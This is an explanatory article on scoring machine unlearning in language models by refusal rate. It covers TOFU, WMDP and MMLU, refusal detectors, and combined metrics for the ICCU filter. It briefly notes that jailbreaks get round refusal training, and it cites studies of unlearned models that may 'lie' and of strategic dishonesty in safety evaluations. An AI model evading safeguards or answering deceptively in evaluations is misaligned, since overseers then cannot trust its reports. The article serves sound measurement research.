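# Refusal rate as a measure of machine unlearning in language models

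## What does it mean to score unlearning by counting refusals?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model stop using some of what it learned while keeping the rest. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn to produce text from collections of writing, much of it copied from the web. Somebody may later want some of that material removed. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, give the usual three reasons: privacy rules such as the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection regulation, copyright disputes, and knowledge that could help someone do serious harm.

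One reason for unlearning is privacy. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. A model trained on the article may answer questions about that person correctly, and the person may want this to stop. Another reason is to remove hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, fear that language models will lower the skill a person needs to build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. The standard safeguard is to train models to decline harmful requests, but attackers get around it with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat that training. A model that no longer has the knowledge could not reveal it even when jailbroken, so Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as a sturdier safeguard than refusal. Later studies, including Pan and Wang's, still score unlearning by counting refusals.

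The most direct way to remove the offending material is to delete it from the training data and train again from scratch. Pan and Wang call this prohibitively expensive, and it would have to be repeated because deletion requests keep arriving for as long as a model is in use. The retrained model therefore serves mainly as a standard of comparison. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) writes $D$ for the full training data, $D_f$ for the part to forget and $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ for the rest. Retraining means running the learning algorithm on $D_r$ alone. Unlearning starts from the model trained on $D$ and tries to produce one close to the retrained model with far less computation.

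Researchers use the terms forget set ($D_f$) and retain set ($D_r$) for both training examples and test questions. Here, the forget set is the examples or questions that carry the knowledge the model should no longer use, and the retain set is those it should handle as before.

### Three sets of questions

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write them from preset attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. A typical question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in (historical fiction). Since these people do not exist, no model's original training data includes facts about them. The experimenter first fine-tunes a model on the 4,000 pairs (a short extra round of training), then tries to remove some of them. The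 experimenter therefore knows exactly where the knowledge came from, and no real person's data is involved. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

The benchmark has three levels, in which the model must forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the invented authors (2, 10 or 20 people, covered by 40, 200 or 400 questions). The other invented authors form the retain set. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) also counts 100 questions about real authors and 117 about general facts, which test for damage beyond the invented authors. At the 1% level, a single question out of 40 moves the refusal rate by 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of that size between two methods is almost meaningless.

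WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 four-choice questions, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. (The first release had 4,157 questions. The total of 3,668 is from the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, and Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the copy in the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, has the same number.) It is a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous, so the experts who wrote it aimed at precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked the proxy against 122 biosecurity questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

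WMDP also differs from TOFU in how researchers use it. Models already have the relevant knowledge from their original training, so researchers don't need to teach it to them by fine-tuning. In the original design, the multiple-choice questions serve only as a test. For unlearning, Li and colleagues used biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub as the forget set, and Wikitext, a body of Wikipedia text, as the retain set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still follows that arrangement.

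MMLU is a test of general ability that was not designed for unlearning research. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and 14,079 of them form the test set. Studies that use WMDP to measure what a model has forgotten usually use MMLU to measure whether it has retained the knowledge it should keep. The two benchmarks overlap somewhat, because MMLU's subjects include virology and computer security. Li and colleagues found that their own unlearning method greatly reduced accuracy on those two subjects.

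### Which methods produce refusals

Unlearning methods differ in what they put in place of the old answer. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them partly on this basis, which is useful here because a refusal is only one possible replacement.

Gradient ascent puts nothing there. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to lower a loss, which is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set, so that the right answer becomes less and less likely. Left alone this tends to ruin the model, so its relatives add a term for the material to keep. Gradient difference, for instance, minimises

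$$-L(D_f, w) + L(D_r, w),$$

where $L$ is the average loss and $w$ the weights. Another variant holds the model's predictions on retain questions close to what they were before. Ye and colleagues also place negative preference optimisation in this family, and they note that such methods put no explicit constraint on what the model outputs instead. The results can be strange. Maini and colleagues put a forget question about the invented author Raven Marais to a model after two passes of unlearning, and the reply began as a sentence about a successful series and broke down into "running running running". The old answer was gone, but nothing in the reply declined the question.

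Representation methods act on a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes between question and answer. The method of Li and colleagues (CUT in the first release, RMU in the published version) pushes the activations at a chosen layer away from their original values on hazardous text and penalises any drift from those values on harmless text. In the first release, this lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Neither part of the method trains the model to refuse. When Li and colleagues attacked a larger model treated this way, it produced gibberish even after 2,500 steps of optimisation. A representation method yields refusals only if its designers deliberately steer the activations towards them.

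The scoring in that experiment could not record refusals, because Li and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability.

Refusal training is the direct route. The experimenter keeps the forget questions, swaps each answer for a sentence such as "I do not know the answer", and fine-tunes on the result. Maini and colleagues used 100 wordings of that sentence and minimised

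$$L(D_r, w) + L(D_f^{\text{idk}}, w),$$

where $D_f^{\text{idk}}$ is the forget set with the new answers. Both terms are ordinary training losses, with no reversed sign, so the model has a definite thing to learn. Counterfactual tuning uses the same trick with an invented fact in place of the refusal, say a false birthplace. A model that has learned this lesson will reply fluently and wrongly, and the reply counts as an answer.

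Filters don't change the model's weights. Pan and Wang's filter, ICCU, groups the forget examples by topic and has a language model write a short rule describing each group. For each question, ICCU finds rules on related topics and has a language model judge whether the question matches any of them. If it does, the system refuses. Otherwise, the original model answers as usual. Pan and Wang acknowledge as a limitation that the knowledge stays in the weights.

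Refusals come by design from refusal training and filters, and otherwise only by special arrangement or by accident. Pan and Wang's comparison on WMDP reflects this, reporting only accuracy for five rival fine-tuning methods and adding a refusal rate only for ICCU. Counting refusals also differs a little between filters and trained models. A filter outputs a yes or a no, but a trained model returns free text, so a refusal detector (a list of phrases, a classifier or another model) has to classify that text as a refusal or not.

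### Two rates from one formula

For any set of questions $D$, the refusal rate is the share that receives a refusal:

$$\mathrm{RR}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} r(x),$$

with $r(x) = 1$ if the response to question $x$ is a refusal and $r(x) = 0$ if it is anything else. Researchers apply the formula twice and hope for opposite results. On forget questions the rate should be high, and its name there is forget-side coverage. On retain or general questions it should be low, and there it measures over-refusal, the refusal of questions that the model ought to answer. (Readers who know selective prediction, the study of models that may abstain, should take care: in that field "coverage" means the share of questions answered, which is the reverse.)

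Each question belongs to one of the two sides and is either refused or not, which makes four boxes. The counts below are for ICCU running as a filter with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They are Pan and Wang's refusal rates multiplied by the sizes of the question sets, with the three WMDP subjects added together and MMLU rounded to 14,000 questions.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
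| Forget question (WMDP) | 3,543 (true positives) | 125 (false negatives) |
| Retain question (MMLU) | about 430 (false positives) | about 13,570 (true negatives) |

The labels in brackets come from detection problems, such as medical tests, with a refusal counted as a positive result. Coverage is the true-positive rate, the share of the top row that was refused (3,543 out of 3,668, or 96.6%). Over-refusal is the false-positive rate, the share of the bottom row that was refused (about 430 out of 14,000, or 3.1%). Each rate is calculated within its own row, so neither is affected by MMLU having almost four times as many questions as WMDP.

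The 96.6% may be a weak guide to how ICCU would perform on new questions, because Pan and Wang appear to have derived its rules from the same WMDP questions they tested it on. They describe dividing the 1,273 biology questions into groups, with one rule for each. Li and colleagues had ruled out using the test questions to build their own method, because they wanted it to generalise from limited samples to a whole field of hazardous knowledge. Pan and Wang did try reworded questions on TOFU, and coverage held up at 94% to 95%. This is somewhat reassuring, although a reworded question is still about the same author.

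The right-hand column, "answered", includes every response that is not a refusal. In the top row, it holds the correct answers that unlearning should prevent, but it would also hold gibberish such as "running running running". A gradient-ascent model that responds to every forget question with gibberish therefore has a coverage of zero, even though it gives no correct answers. In the bottom row, the column counts right and wrong answers to MMLU questions together.

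A program that ignores its input and always returns "I do not know" would refuse all 3,668 WMDP questions in the table, for a coverage of 100%, which is higher than ICCU's. It would also refuse all 14,000 MMLU questions, and only the resulting over-refusal rate of 100% shows that the program is worthless. A model that never refuses has an over-refusal rate of zero, better than ICCU's 3.1%, but it may have forgotten nothing, and only its coverage of zero reveals the problem. Ye and colleagues make the same point about accuracy. Wrecking a model trivially erases the target knowledge along with everything else, so a forgetting score is meaningful only alongside a score for what the model kept.

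## How is a response judged to be a refusal?

The formula for the refusal rate takes $r(x)$ as given, but someone has to decide which responses score 1, and many are neither a clean refusal nor a clean answer. Take the TOFU question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, and suppose that a model meant to have forgotten her gives one of these replies:

- a hedged answer: "I'm not certain, but I believe she writes historical fiction."
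- a refusal followed by the answer: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that. She writes historical fiction."
- gibberish: "I'm I'm I'm I'm"
- a fluent invention: "She is best known for her science fiction."

None of the four responses should count as a refusal. The hedged answer and the apology reveal her genre, and the gibberish and the invented answer don't indicate that the model cannot answer. Detectors differ in which of the four they misclassify.

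### Matching phrases

Refusal training teaches a model fixed sentences, so the simplest detector checks whether the response exactly matches one of them. It correctly classifies all four replies above as non-refusals. Nearly all its errors are missed refusals. For example, if a model learned "I do not know the answer" but replies "I don't know the answer", the reply isn't counted as a refusal. The exact-match rate is therefore best read as a lower bound on the true refusal rate.

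Pattern lists count more responses as refusals. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), a study of unlearning in models that handle both images and text, counts a response as a refusal if it contains any string on a list. Some of the strings, such as "cannot assist" and "refuse to", are likely to indicate a refusal. Others, such as "dangerous", "harmful", "illegal" and "I don't think", are common in ordinary answers. A correct answer to a biosecurity question could easily call a pathogen dangerous and be counted as a refusal. The list also includes "I'm sorry", so it would count the apology followed by Montenegro's genre. A list that included expressions of doubt would also count the hedged answer. The fluent invention contains no refusal phrase, so it would correctly be left out.

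Pattern lists also miss refusals with unusual wording. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) trains models on refusals such as "Let's not dwell on topics that are not fruitful", which contains none of the usual phrases. A model that learned this sentence perfectly could have a measured refusal rate close to zero. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, also do not reliably use the standard phrasing.

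TOFU adds a small error because some of its reference answers are worded like refusals. According to *REDaCT* (2026), this applies to 4 of the 400 answers at the 10% level, such as one stating that no definitive information is available about an author's influences. A model that remembered everything and recited those answers could register a coverage of about 1%.

The accuracy of phrase matching depends on the responses being judged. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three of the authors labelled responses to XSTest, a set of unsafe requests mixed with harmless ones that resemble them. On the responses where all three agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, did so 96.3% of the time. These figures leave out the hardest cases, which were mostly partial compliance. Phrase matching did much worse in *A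 Blind Spot in Alignment*, for which Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked models to design toxins and had people label 200 of the responses. When it flagged a refusal, it was right 93.0% of the time, but it found only 56.4% of the refusals. A language model fine-tuned to recognise refusals found 92.6% of them, but was right only 87.0% of the time when it flagged one.

### Asking another model

A judging model reads the whole response, so it can detect when an apology leads into an answer. Whether it counts that response as a refusal depends on its instructions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gave its judge, Claude Opus 4.7, written rules for six kinds of difficult case. A vague deflection with no content counts as a refusal, and so does a reply to a harmful request that stays on topic but leaves out the usable details. A request for clarification goes into a separate "ambiguous"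 class. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used nearly the opposite rule for partial answers, after a GPT-4.1-mini judge had wrongly flagged refusals followed by general information. A reply that explains the background but withholds the usable details could therefore raise the refusal rate in one study and lower it in the other. Both rules are defensible, but the refusal rates they produce are not comparable.

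A judge can use more than two grades to avoid forcing such replies into a yes or a no. *MLUBench* (2026) gives GPT-4o the question, the true answer and the response. The top grade goes to sensible replies that reveal nothing, and a separate grade covers replies that open with an apology and then slip into facts or gibberish. With the true answer, GPT-4o can check whether the facts after the apology are the forgotten ones without relying on its own knowledge. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, have GPT-4o-mini score refusal, leakage and naturalness separately. A reply that apologises and then gives Montenegro's genre can then accurately score high on both refusal and leakage. They judged only 50 responses but checked the scores for consistency with a second model.

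*Think Before Refusal* (2025) notes that a safety-trained judge might refuse to assess responses when the material looks dangerous, which is a concern for a benchmark such as WMDP. That study used a keyword list instead. People then had to review the responses because the list included "I don't", a phrase that could appear in almost any answer. Smaller classifiers trained to spot refusals are another option, but *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that their generic training data may not cover the way a particular application declines requests.

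### Measuring similarity to a refusal

In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) do not make a yes-or-no decision about whether a response is a refusal. Their unlearning method pushes a model's activations on forget questions towards its activations on questions it already declines, and they wanted to know how good the resulting refusals were. They could not use substring matching to tell whether a response was coherent. The probability that a response begins with "I" was a worse measure, because responses became gibberish made up of repeated "I"s as that probability rose.

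Their alternative, refusal quality, uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a piece of text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For a response $y$ and a reference refusal $z$ with vectors $e(y)$ and $e(z)$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(y, z) = \frac{e(y) \cdot e(z)}{\lVert e(y) \rVert \, \lVert e(z) \rVert}.$$

Refusal quality measures how close a model's responses come to reference refusals such as "I don't have the specifics you're looking for". Closeness is the cosine similarity between the vectors that represent the response and the reference, which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way.

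A model that does not refuse can still score well above zero. Shen and colleagues measured the score for Llama2-7B on PISTOL, a set of questions about invented contracts. A model retrained without the forgotten contract scored 0.355, although its sample response was a wrong date. Models unlearned with gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation also made up dates, and scored 0.353 and 0.352. So a model that does not refuse at all scores about 0.35 on this test. LUNAR, whose sample response explains that it cannot determine the contract's effective date, scored 0.677.

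A refusal quality score doesn't show what share of questions a model refused. DPO, a method that trains the model to prefer variations of "I don't know", scored 0.524. It would average about 0.52 if half its responses were as good as LUNAR's and half were made-up answers, and its refusal rate would then be 50%. It would average the same if every response were a curt refusal only loosely similar to the references, like its sample response, "I'm not sure what you're asking", but its refusal rate would then be 100%. On TOFU the scores are even closer together, with 0.509 for negative preference optimisation, which does not train on refusals, 0.515 for DPO and 0.608 for LUNAR. Refusal quality can still rank methods whose outputs someone has also read.

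Low similarity to the true answer does not reliably identify a refusal, because a fluent fabrication also has little in common with that answer. Refusals can also be similar to the true answer. *REDaCT* found that a refusal that repeats the name in the question has a cosine similarity of about 0.75 to the true answer, even though it reveals nothing.

### Recording a filter's verdict

When a filter triggers the refusals, they can be counted without reading any responses. In the main version of ICCU, Pan and Wang count the filter's verdicts to refuse, which come before any answer is generated. For the TOFU tests, they used models that had never seen the benchmark's invented authors and so had nothing to forget. The resulting rate shows how well the filter recognises questions about the material to be forgotten, without any error from a refusal detector.

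The filter's verdict does not cover what happens afterwards. If the filter lets through a harmless virology question from MMLU and the chat model behind it declines because of its own safety training, the user gets a refusal that the filter's over-refusal rate does not include. The hedged answer about Montenegro would also go unrecorded if the filter failed to stop the question.

Pan and Wang also tried a version in which a single call to the model produces both a verdict and a candidate answer. If the verdict is to refuse, a refusal replaces the answer. With Qwen3-14B, this version lowered coverage from 96.0% to 91.1% in biology and from 94.3% to 88.8% in cybersecurity, but raised it slightly in chemistry. Both versions used the same rules and questions, so even a filter's refusal rate depends on how its designers ask for the verdict.

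### Correcting for a detector's errors

If researchers know how often a detector errs, they can partly undo the damage. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the necessary figures for theirs. It is a pattern detector that looks for phrases such as "I don't know", for single words such as "sorry", "unknown" and "unclear", and for the sentence "No." (A correct "No." to a yes-or-no question would count as a refusal.) They compared it with the judgements of GPT-4.1-mini on 4,000 responses from four unlearning methods:

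- Precision was 87.6%: of the responses the detector flagged, this share were refusals according to the judge.
- Recall was 90.6%: of the judge's refusals, the detector flagged this share.
- The false-positive rate was 2.3%: of the responses the judge did not consider refusals, the detector flagged this share.

Let $p$ be the true refusal rate, $q$ the observed one, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. The detector flags a share $R$ of the real refusals and a share $F$ of everything else, so

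$$q = Rp + F(1 - p), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad p = \frac{q - F}{R - F}.$$

The highest refusal rate Gu and colleagues found for a model trained on "I don't know" responses was 63.41%. (They first applied RMU, the representation method of Li and colleagues, and then refusal training.) The correction gives

$$p = \frac{0.6341 - 0.023}{0.906 - 0.023} \approx 0.69.$$

So the model probably refused about 69% of the questions, and the detector missed some of its refusals. With RMU alone, the observed rate was 1.36%, which is lower than the false-positive rate. The formula then gives about −1%, which is impossible, so the true rate is best treated as indistinguishable from zero. The same applies to the original model's 1.85%. The difference between these two rates is therefore not evidence that RMU made the model less willing to refuse.

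With these error rates, the detector overstates true refusal rates below about 20%, where false alarms outnumber missed refusals, and understates higher ones. The measured differences between methods are also too small, so the formula multiplies each one by $1/(R - F)$, or about 1.13.

The formula leaves out precision because precision depends on how common refusals are. The three published figures imply that only about 15% of the 4,000 responses were refusals. For a model that truly refuses 69% of questions, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%. For a model that refuses 1%, its precision would be about 28%, so most of the flagged responses would be false positives. A single precision figure, even a high one, therefore gives little assurance when a study uses the detector to measure over-refusal, where true refusals should be rare.

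The correction assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same for every method, which is doubtful. Quan and colleagues found a recall of only 56.4% with a different list and different responses. Recall could also be higher than assumed, since a model trained on a few stock sentences might use only phrases that the list covers. If recall were 100%, the observed 63.41% would correspond to a true refusal rate of 62.5% instead of 69%. The false-positive rate may vary too. Gu and colleagues used about 1,200 questions, so at a rate of 2.3% a model that never refused should have triggered about 28 false alarms, but the observed 1.36% for RMU amounts to about 16. Chance could account for some of the gap, but the detector may also make fewer false alarms on RMU's output. Checking a sample of responses from each method separately would show whether the rates differ.

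The correction estimates the refusal rate based on GPT-4.1-mini's judgments, but *Strategic Dishonesty* found that a judge built on the same model mishandled partial refusals. Researchers need human labels to estimate the rate based on people's judgments.

### Changing the prompt or the sampling

Even with a perfect detector, a model's refusal rate would depend on the prompt. Gu and colleagues used two system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. One tells the model only that it is a helpful assistant, and the other adds that it should refuse if it does not know the answer or is not confident. This added instruction can turn a guess or a hedged answer into a refusal, if the model can follow it. Gu and colleagues found that representation methods and gradient-ascent methods still produced few refusals with the instruction. Their main comparison gives one rate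 per method, so it does not show how much the instruction increased refusals for the other methods.

The rate without the reminder is closer to what an ordinary user would see, while the rate with it shows whether the model can decline when invited to. Both are worth knowing, but a study should use the same prompt for forget and retain questions. The reminder could raise over-refusal too, and a study that used it only on the forget side would make its method look better than it is. (Some researchers instead add an "I don't know" option to multiple-choice questions, which removes the need for a detector but has problems of its own.)

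The result also depends on how the question is worded. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) asks each forget question in several paraphrases and scores it by the worst case, so one correct answer is enough to show that the model still has the information. A refusal rate built the same way would count only questions that the model refused in every wording, so it could never exceed the rate for any single wording.

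The last choice is how to generate the response. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so each question gets one fixed response. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next.

Greedy decoding exaggerates whichever behaviour is slightly more likely, so it is a poor guide to what users see if the deployed system samples. Suppose a model's first word determines whether it refuses or answers, and on every forget question it starts a refusal with probability 0.6 and an answer with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding would give a coverage of 100%, and sampling would give about 60%. With sampling, a user who asked the same question five times would have a $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%, chance of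 getting at least one answer. If the probability of refusal were 0.4 instead, coverage would be zero under greedy decoding and about 40% under sampling.

Repeated sampling gives a better estimate. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* collected eight responses to each of 461 prompts from each of two models, enough to separate prompts that a model always refuses from those it refuses half the time. Gu and colleagues specify greedy decoding for one of their other tests but not for the refusal rate. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the amount of reasoning allowed is another setting. *R-TOFU* (2025), a version of TOFU for such models, therefore measures the overlap between a model's responses and the forgotten answers under three settings, from the model's usual reasoning down to none.

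## How are the forget-side and retain-side rates read together?

Pan and Wang report refusal rates on both the forget and retain sides for ICCU and two rival filters, so their results illustrate how to read the two rates together.

ICCU decides in two steps. In advance, it turns each forget question into a vector with an embedding model (another name for a sentence encoder), sorts the vectors into groups, and stores the centre of each group along with the group's written rule. When a user asks a question $x$, ICCU computes the distance to the nearest centre,

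$$d(x) = \min_n \bigl(1 - \langle e(x), c_n \rangle\bigr),$$

where $e(x)$ is the question's vector, $c_n$ is the centre of group $n$, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is larger for more similar texts. If the distance is above a threshold, the question goes straight to the chat model. Otherwise a language model reads the question together with the rules of the three nearest groups and outputs YES if any of them matches, in which case ICCU refuses.

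Pan and Wang set the distance threshold so that 95% of each deletion request's own forget questions fall within it, and later requests can only loosen it. At least 95% of those questions therefore pass the distance check, and only the rule check can bring coverage much below that.

### ICCU against two simpler filters

Both competing methods come from Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), who tested in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* whether prompts and filters around an unchanged model could match fine-tuning on unlearning benchmarks. Their WMDP filter uses a language model to check whether the text contains topics such as biology and computer science. If it does, the filter then has the model judge whether the text would be appropriate for a general college exam in those subjects, and a no triggers the filter. Thaker and colleagues then told the chat model to give a random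 incorrect answer, whereas Pan and Wang count the same result as a refusal.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted filter, Qwen3-14B | 0.470 | 0.596 | 0.757 | 0.284 |
| ICCU, Qwen3-14B | 0.960 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.033 |
| Prompted filter, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.395 | 0.637 | 0.328 | 0.145 |
| ICCU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.934 | 0.031 |

The first three columns measure coverage and the last measures over-refusal. ICCU does better in every column, so there is no trade-off to weigh between the two. But the comparison is uneven because the prompted filter uses no WMDP questions, while ICCU's threshold and apparently its rules come from the test questions. The prompt also doesn't mention chemistry, which may be why the two models differ so much on that subject.

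For TOFU, the prompted filter receives a list of all the authors to forget and checks whether the question is about any of them. The second comparison method is a classifier trained on labelled forget and retain questions. It is a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. WMDP has no labelled retain set, so Pan and Wang tried the classifier only on TOFU. The table gives coverage first and over-refusal second, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the underlying model.

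| | Prompted filter | Trained classifier | ICCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% level | 0.675 / 0.179 | 1.000 / 0.097 | 0.975 / 0.075 |
| 5% level | 0.495 / 0.167 | 1.000 / 0.048 | 0.940 / 0.039 |
| 10% level | 0.507 / 0.148 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.925 / 0.006 |

With Llama-2-7B, ICCU and the classifier score about the same as here, but the prompted filter's coverage drops to around 20%.

The classifier's coverage is perfect because it was tested on its training questions, and Pan and Wang say it benefits from overfitting. When they translated the questions into Portuguese, its coverage at the 10% level fell from 100% to 11.5%, while ICCU's stayed at 92.5%. The classifier's over-refusal remained zero, but only because it now refused almost nothing.

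ICCU has the opposite problem in Chinese. Its coverage at the 10% level is 90.7%, close to the 92.5% it reaches in English, but over-refusal rises from 0.6% to 27.7%. Testing only forget questions would miss this difference between the languages. Pan and Wang put the increase down to the embedding model, which places forget and retain questions too close together in Chinese.

The TOFU table omits a plain keyword search that Thaker and colleagues also tried, which withholds the answer whenever a forgotten author's name appears. It withheld 100%, 94% and 92% of forget answers at the three levels, about the same as ICCU, and left every retain answer correct. Keyword search does well because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. Maini and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to include the full name in the question. Good rates on TOFU therefore don't show that a filter can recognise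 a topic without a name to match.

### Combining the rates into one score

The forget-side rate alone can rank a useless filter first, which is why a single score combining both rates is appealing. When Thaker and colleagues used the small model LLaMA-2-7B as their filter at the 5% level, it withheld 99.5% of forget answers, compared with 97.5% for GPT-4. But only 9.9% of retain questions still received a correct answer with LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 99.6% with GPT-4.

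The simplest combined score is coverage minus over-refusal, which statisticians call Youden's index. For Qwen3-14B on the biology questions, it is 0.960 − 0.033 = 0.927 for ICCU and 0.470 − 0.284 = 0.186 for the prompted filter. A program that refuses everything, refuses nothing or refuses at random scores zero. The index doesn't depend on how many questions of each kind the test contains, so it is easy to compare across studies. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how well a method would perform in a deployed system where one kind is far more common than the other.

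Suppose that one question in 1,000 is a forget question and that ICCU keeps the rates it had with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 96.8% coverage in biology and 3.1% over-refusal. A million questions would then include 1,000 forget questions, of which ICCU would refuse 968. It would also refuse 30,969 of the other 999,000. Only 968 of its 31,937 refusals, or 3%, would be correct. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of forget questions, $C$ the coverage and $O$ the over-refusal rate, the share of refusals that are correct (the precision) is

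$$P = \frac{\pi C}{\pi C + (1-\pi)\,O}.$$

With the same two rates, precision would be 97% if half of all questions were forget questions and 24% if one in 100 were. If one in 1,000 were, over-refusal would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the refusals to be correct.

The one-in-1,000 share is an assumption, and the true share could be far lower for facts about one private person. Over-refusal in real use may also differ from 3.1%, because MMLU consists of exam questions, most of which are presumably closer to hazardous biology than a request to shorten an email. The 3% is therefore not a forecast for ICCU, but an over-refusal rate that looks negligible in a table can still account for nearly all the refusals users see.

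F1, a common score for classifiers, combines precision with coverage:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P + C}.$$

F1 depends on the share of forget questions because precision does. Calculating F1 from a benchmark therefore implicitly assumes that forget questions are as common among users' questions as they are in the benchmark.

Expected cost makes the assumptions explicit. If $c_m$ is the cost of answering a forget question and $c_o$ the cost of a needless refusal, the average cost per question is

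$$\pi (1 - C)\, c_m + (1 - \pi)\, O\, c_o.$$

The next table applies all three scores to the Qwen3-14B figures for biology. The last row assumes that one in 1,000 questions is a forget question and that answering a forget question is as bad as 100 needless refusals.

| | ICCU | Prompted filter | Always refuses | Never refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage minus over-refusal | 0.927 | 0.186 | 0 | 0 |
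| F1, half are forget questions | 0.963 | 0.536 | 0.667 | 0 |
| F1, benchmark mix (1,273 to 14,000) | 0.827 | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0 |
| F1, one in 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Cost per 1,000 questions, in needless refusals | 37 | 337 | 999 | 100 |

On an even mix, F1 ranks a program that refuses everything above the prompted filter. The cost row is harsher still, since the prompted filter comes out worse than having no filter at all. Using a filter is cheaper than never refusing only if

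$$\frac{c_m}{c_o} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{O}{C}.$$

If one question in 1,000 is a forget question, ICCU is better than no filter only when a leaked answer is more than about 34 times as bad as a needless refusal. For the prompted filter, the threshold is about 600. Someone who thinks a leaked answer is ten times as bad should therefore use neither. For instructions that could help build a biological weapon, a ratio far above 600 is easy to defend, and at that ratio even the prompted filter is better than none.

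Youden's index gives the same ranking as expected cost when $\pi c_m = (1-\pi) c_o$. If one prompt in 1,000 is on the forget side, this means counting one leaked answer as heavily as 999 needless refusals. Researchers who report the index rarely intend this ratio. It may be reasonable for hazardous knowledge, but it is absurd when the forgotten fact is an author's favourite genre.

The choice of score matters most when each filter is ahead on one rate. At TOFU's 1% level, the trained classifier has higher coverage than ICCU (1.000 to 0.975) but also more over-refusal (0.097 to 0.075). Their scores on Youden's index are nearly equal, at 0.903 and 0.900. If one question in 100 were a forget question, the classifier would have the lower expected cost only if a leaked answer were more than about 87 times as bad as a needless refusal. However, that calculation treats every refusal counted in the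 over-refusal rates as needless, and many of them were correct.

### Forgotten authors in the retain set

Pan and Wang treat TOFU's three levels as successive deletion requests of 1%, 5% and 10%, and measure the rates in their main TOFU table after processing all three. The retain set for the 1% level, Retain99, consists of the other 99% of TOFU's authors. If the levels are nested, so that the 2 authors in the smallest are among the 10 in the next and those 10 are among the 20 in the largest, Retain99 still contains 18 authors that the filter has by then been instructed to refuse questions about. They account for 360 of its 3,960 questions (9.1%). Retain95 contains 10 such authors, who account for 200 of its 3,800 questions (5.3%), and Retain90 contains none.

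A perfect filter would refuse all 360 questions and so receive an over-refusal rate of 9.1% on Retain99, which is worse than ICCU's 7.5%.

The forget levels are almost certainly nested, with each smaller set inside the larger ones, though Pan and Wang do not say whether they are. The prompted filter's results support this. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the filter refused about 203 of the 400 forget questions at the 10% level and 27 of the 40 at the 1% level. If the smaller set lies inside the larger, it refused 176 of the remaining 360. It also refused 14.8% of the 3,600 questions in Retain90, or about 533. That predicts 709 refusals among the 3,960 questions in Retain99, or 17.9%, which matches the table. The same calculation for Retain95 gives 16.8%, against a reported 16.7%. With Llama-2-7B, the predictions are 3.2% and 2.6%, and both match the reported rates.

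With only the rules for the 1% level active, ICCU refused 2.4% of Retain99. Adding the rules for the 5% level raised this to 4.8%, and adding those for the 10% level raised it to 7.5%. The share of Retain99 that ICCU should refuse also rises, from zero to 4.0% and then to 9.1%. Correct refusals could therefore account for the whole increase, which need not mean that each new request makes the filter refuse more questions it should answer.

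ICCU's figures are less consistent with each other than the prompted filter's, so subtracting the correct refusals from its 7.5% refusal rate on Retain99 may not give a reliable over-refusal rate. Its coverage and its rate on Retain90 imply that it should have refused 8.9% of Retain99. Perhaps some setting differed between the splits. ICCU's 0.6% refusal rate on Retain90 is the safest measure of its over-refusal, because every refusal on that split is an error.

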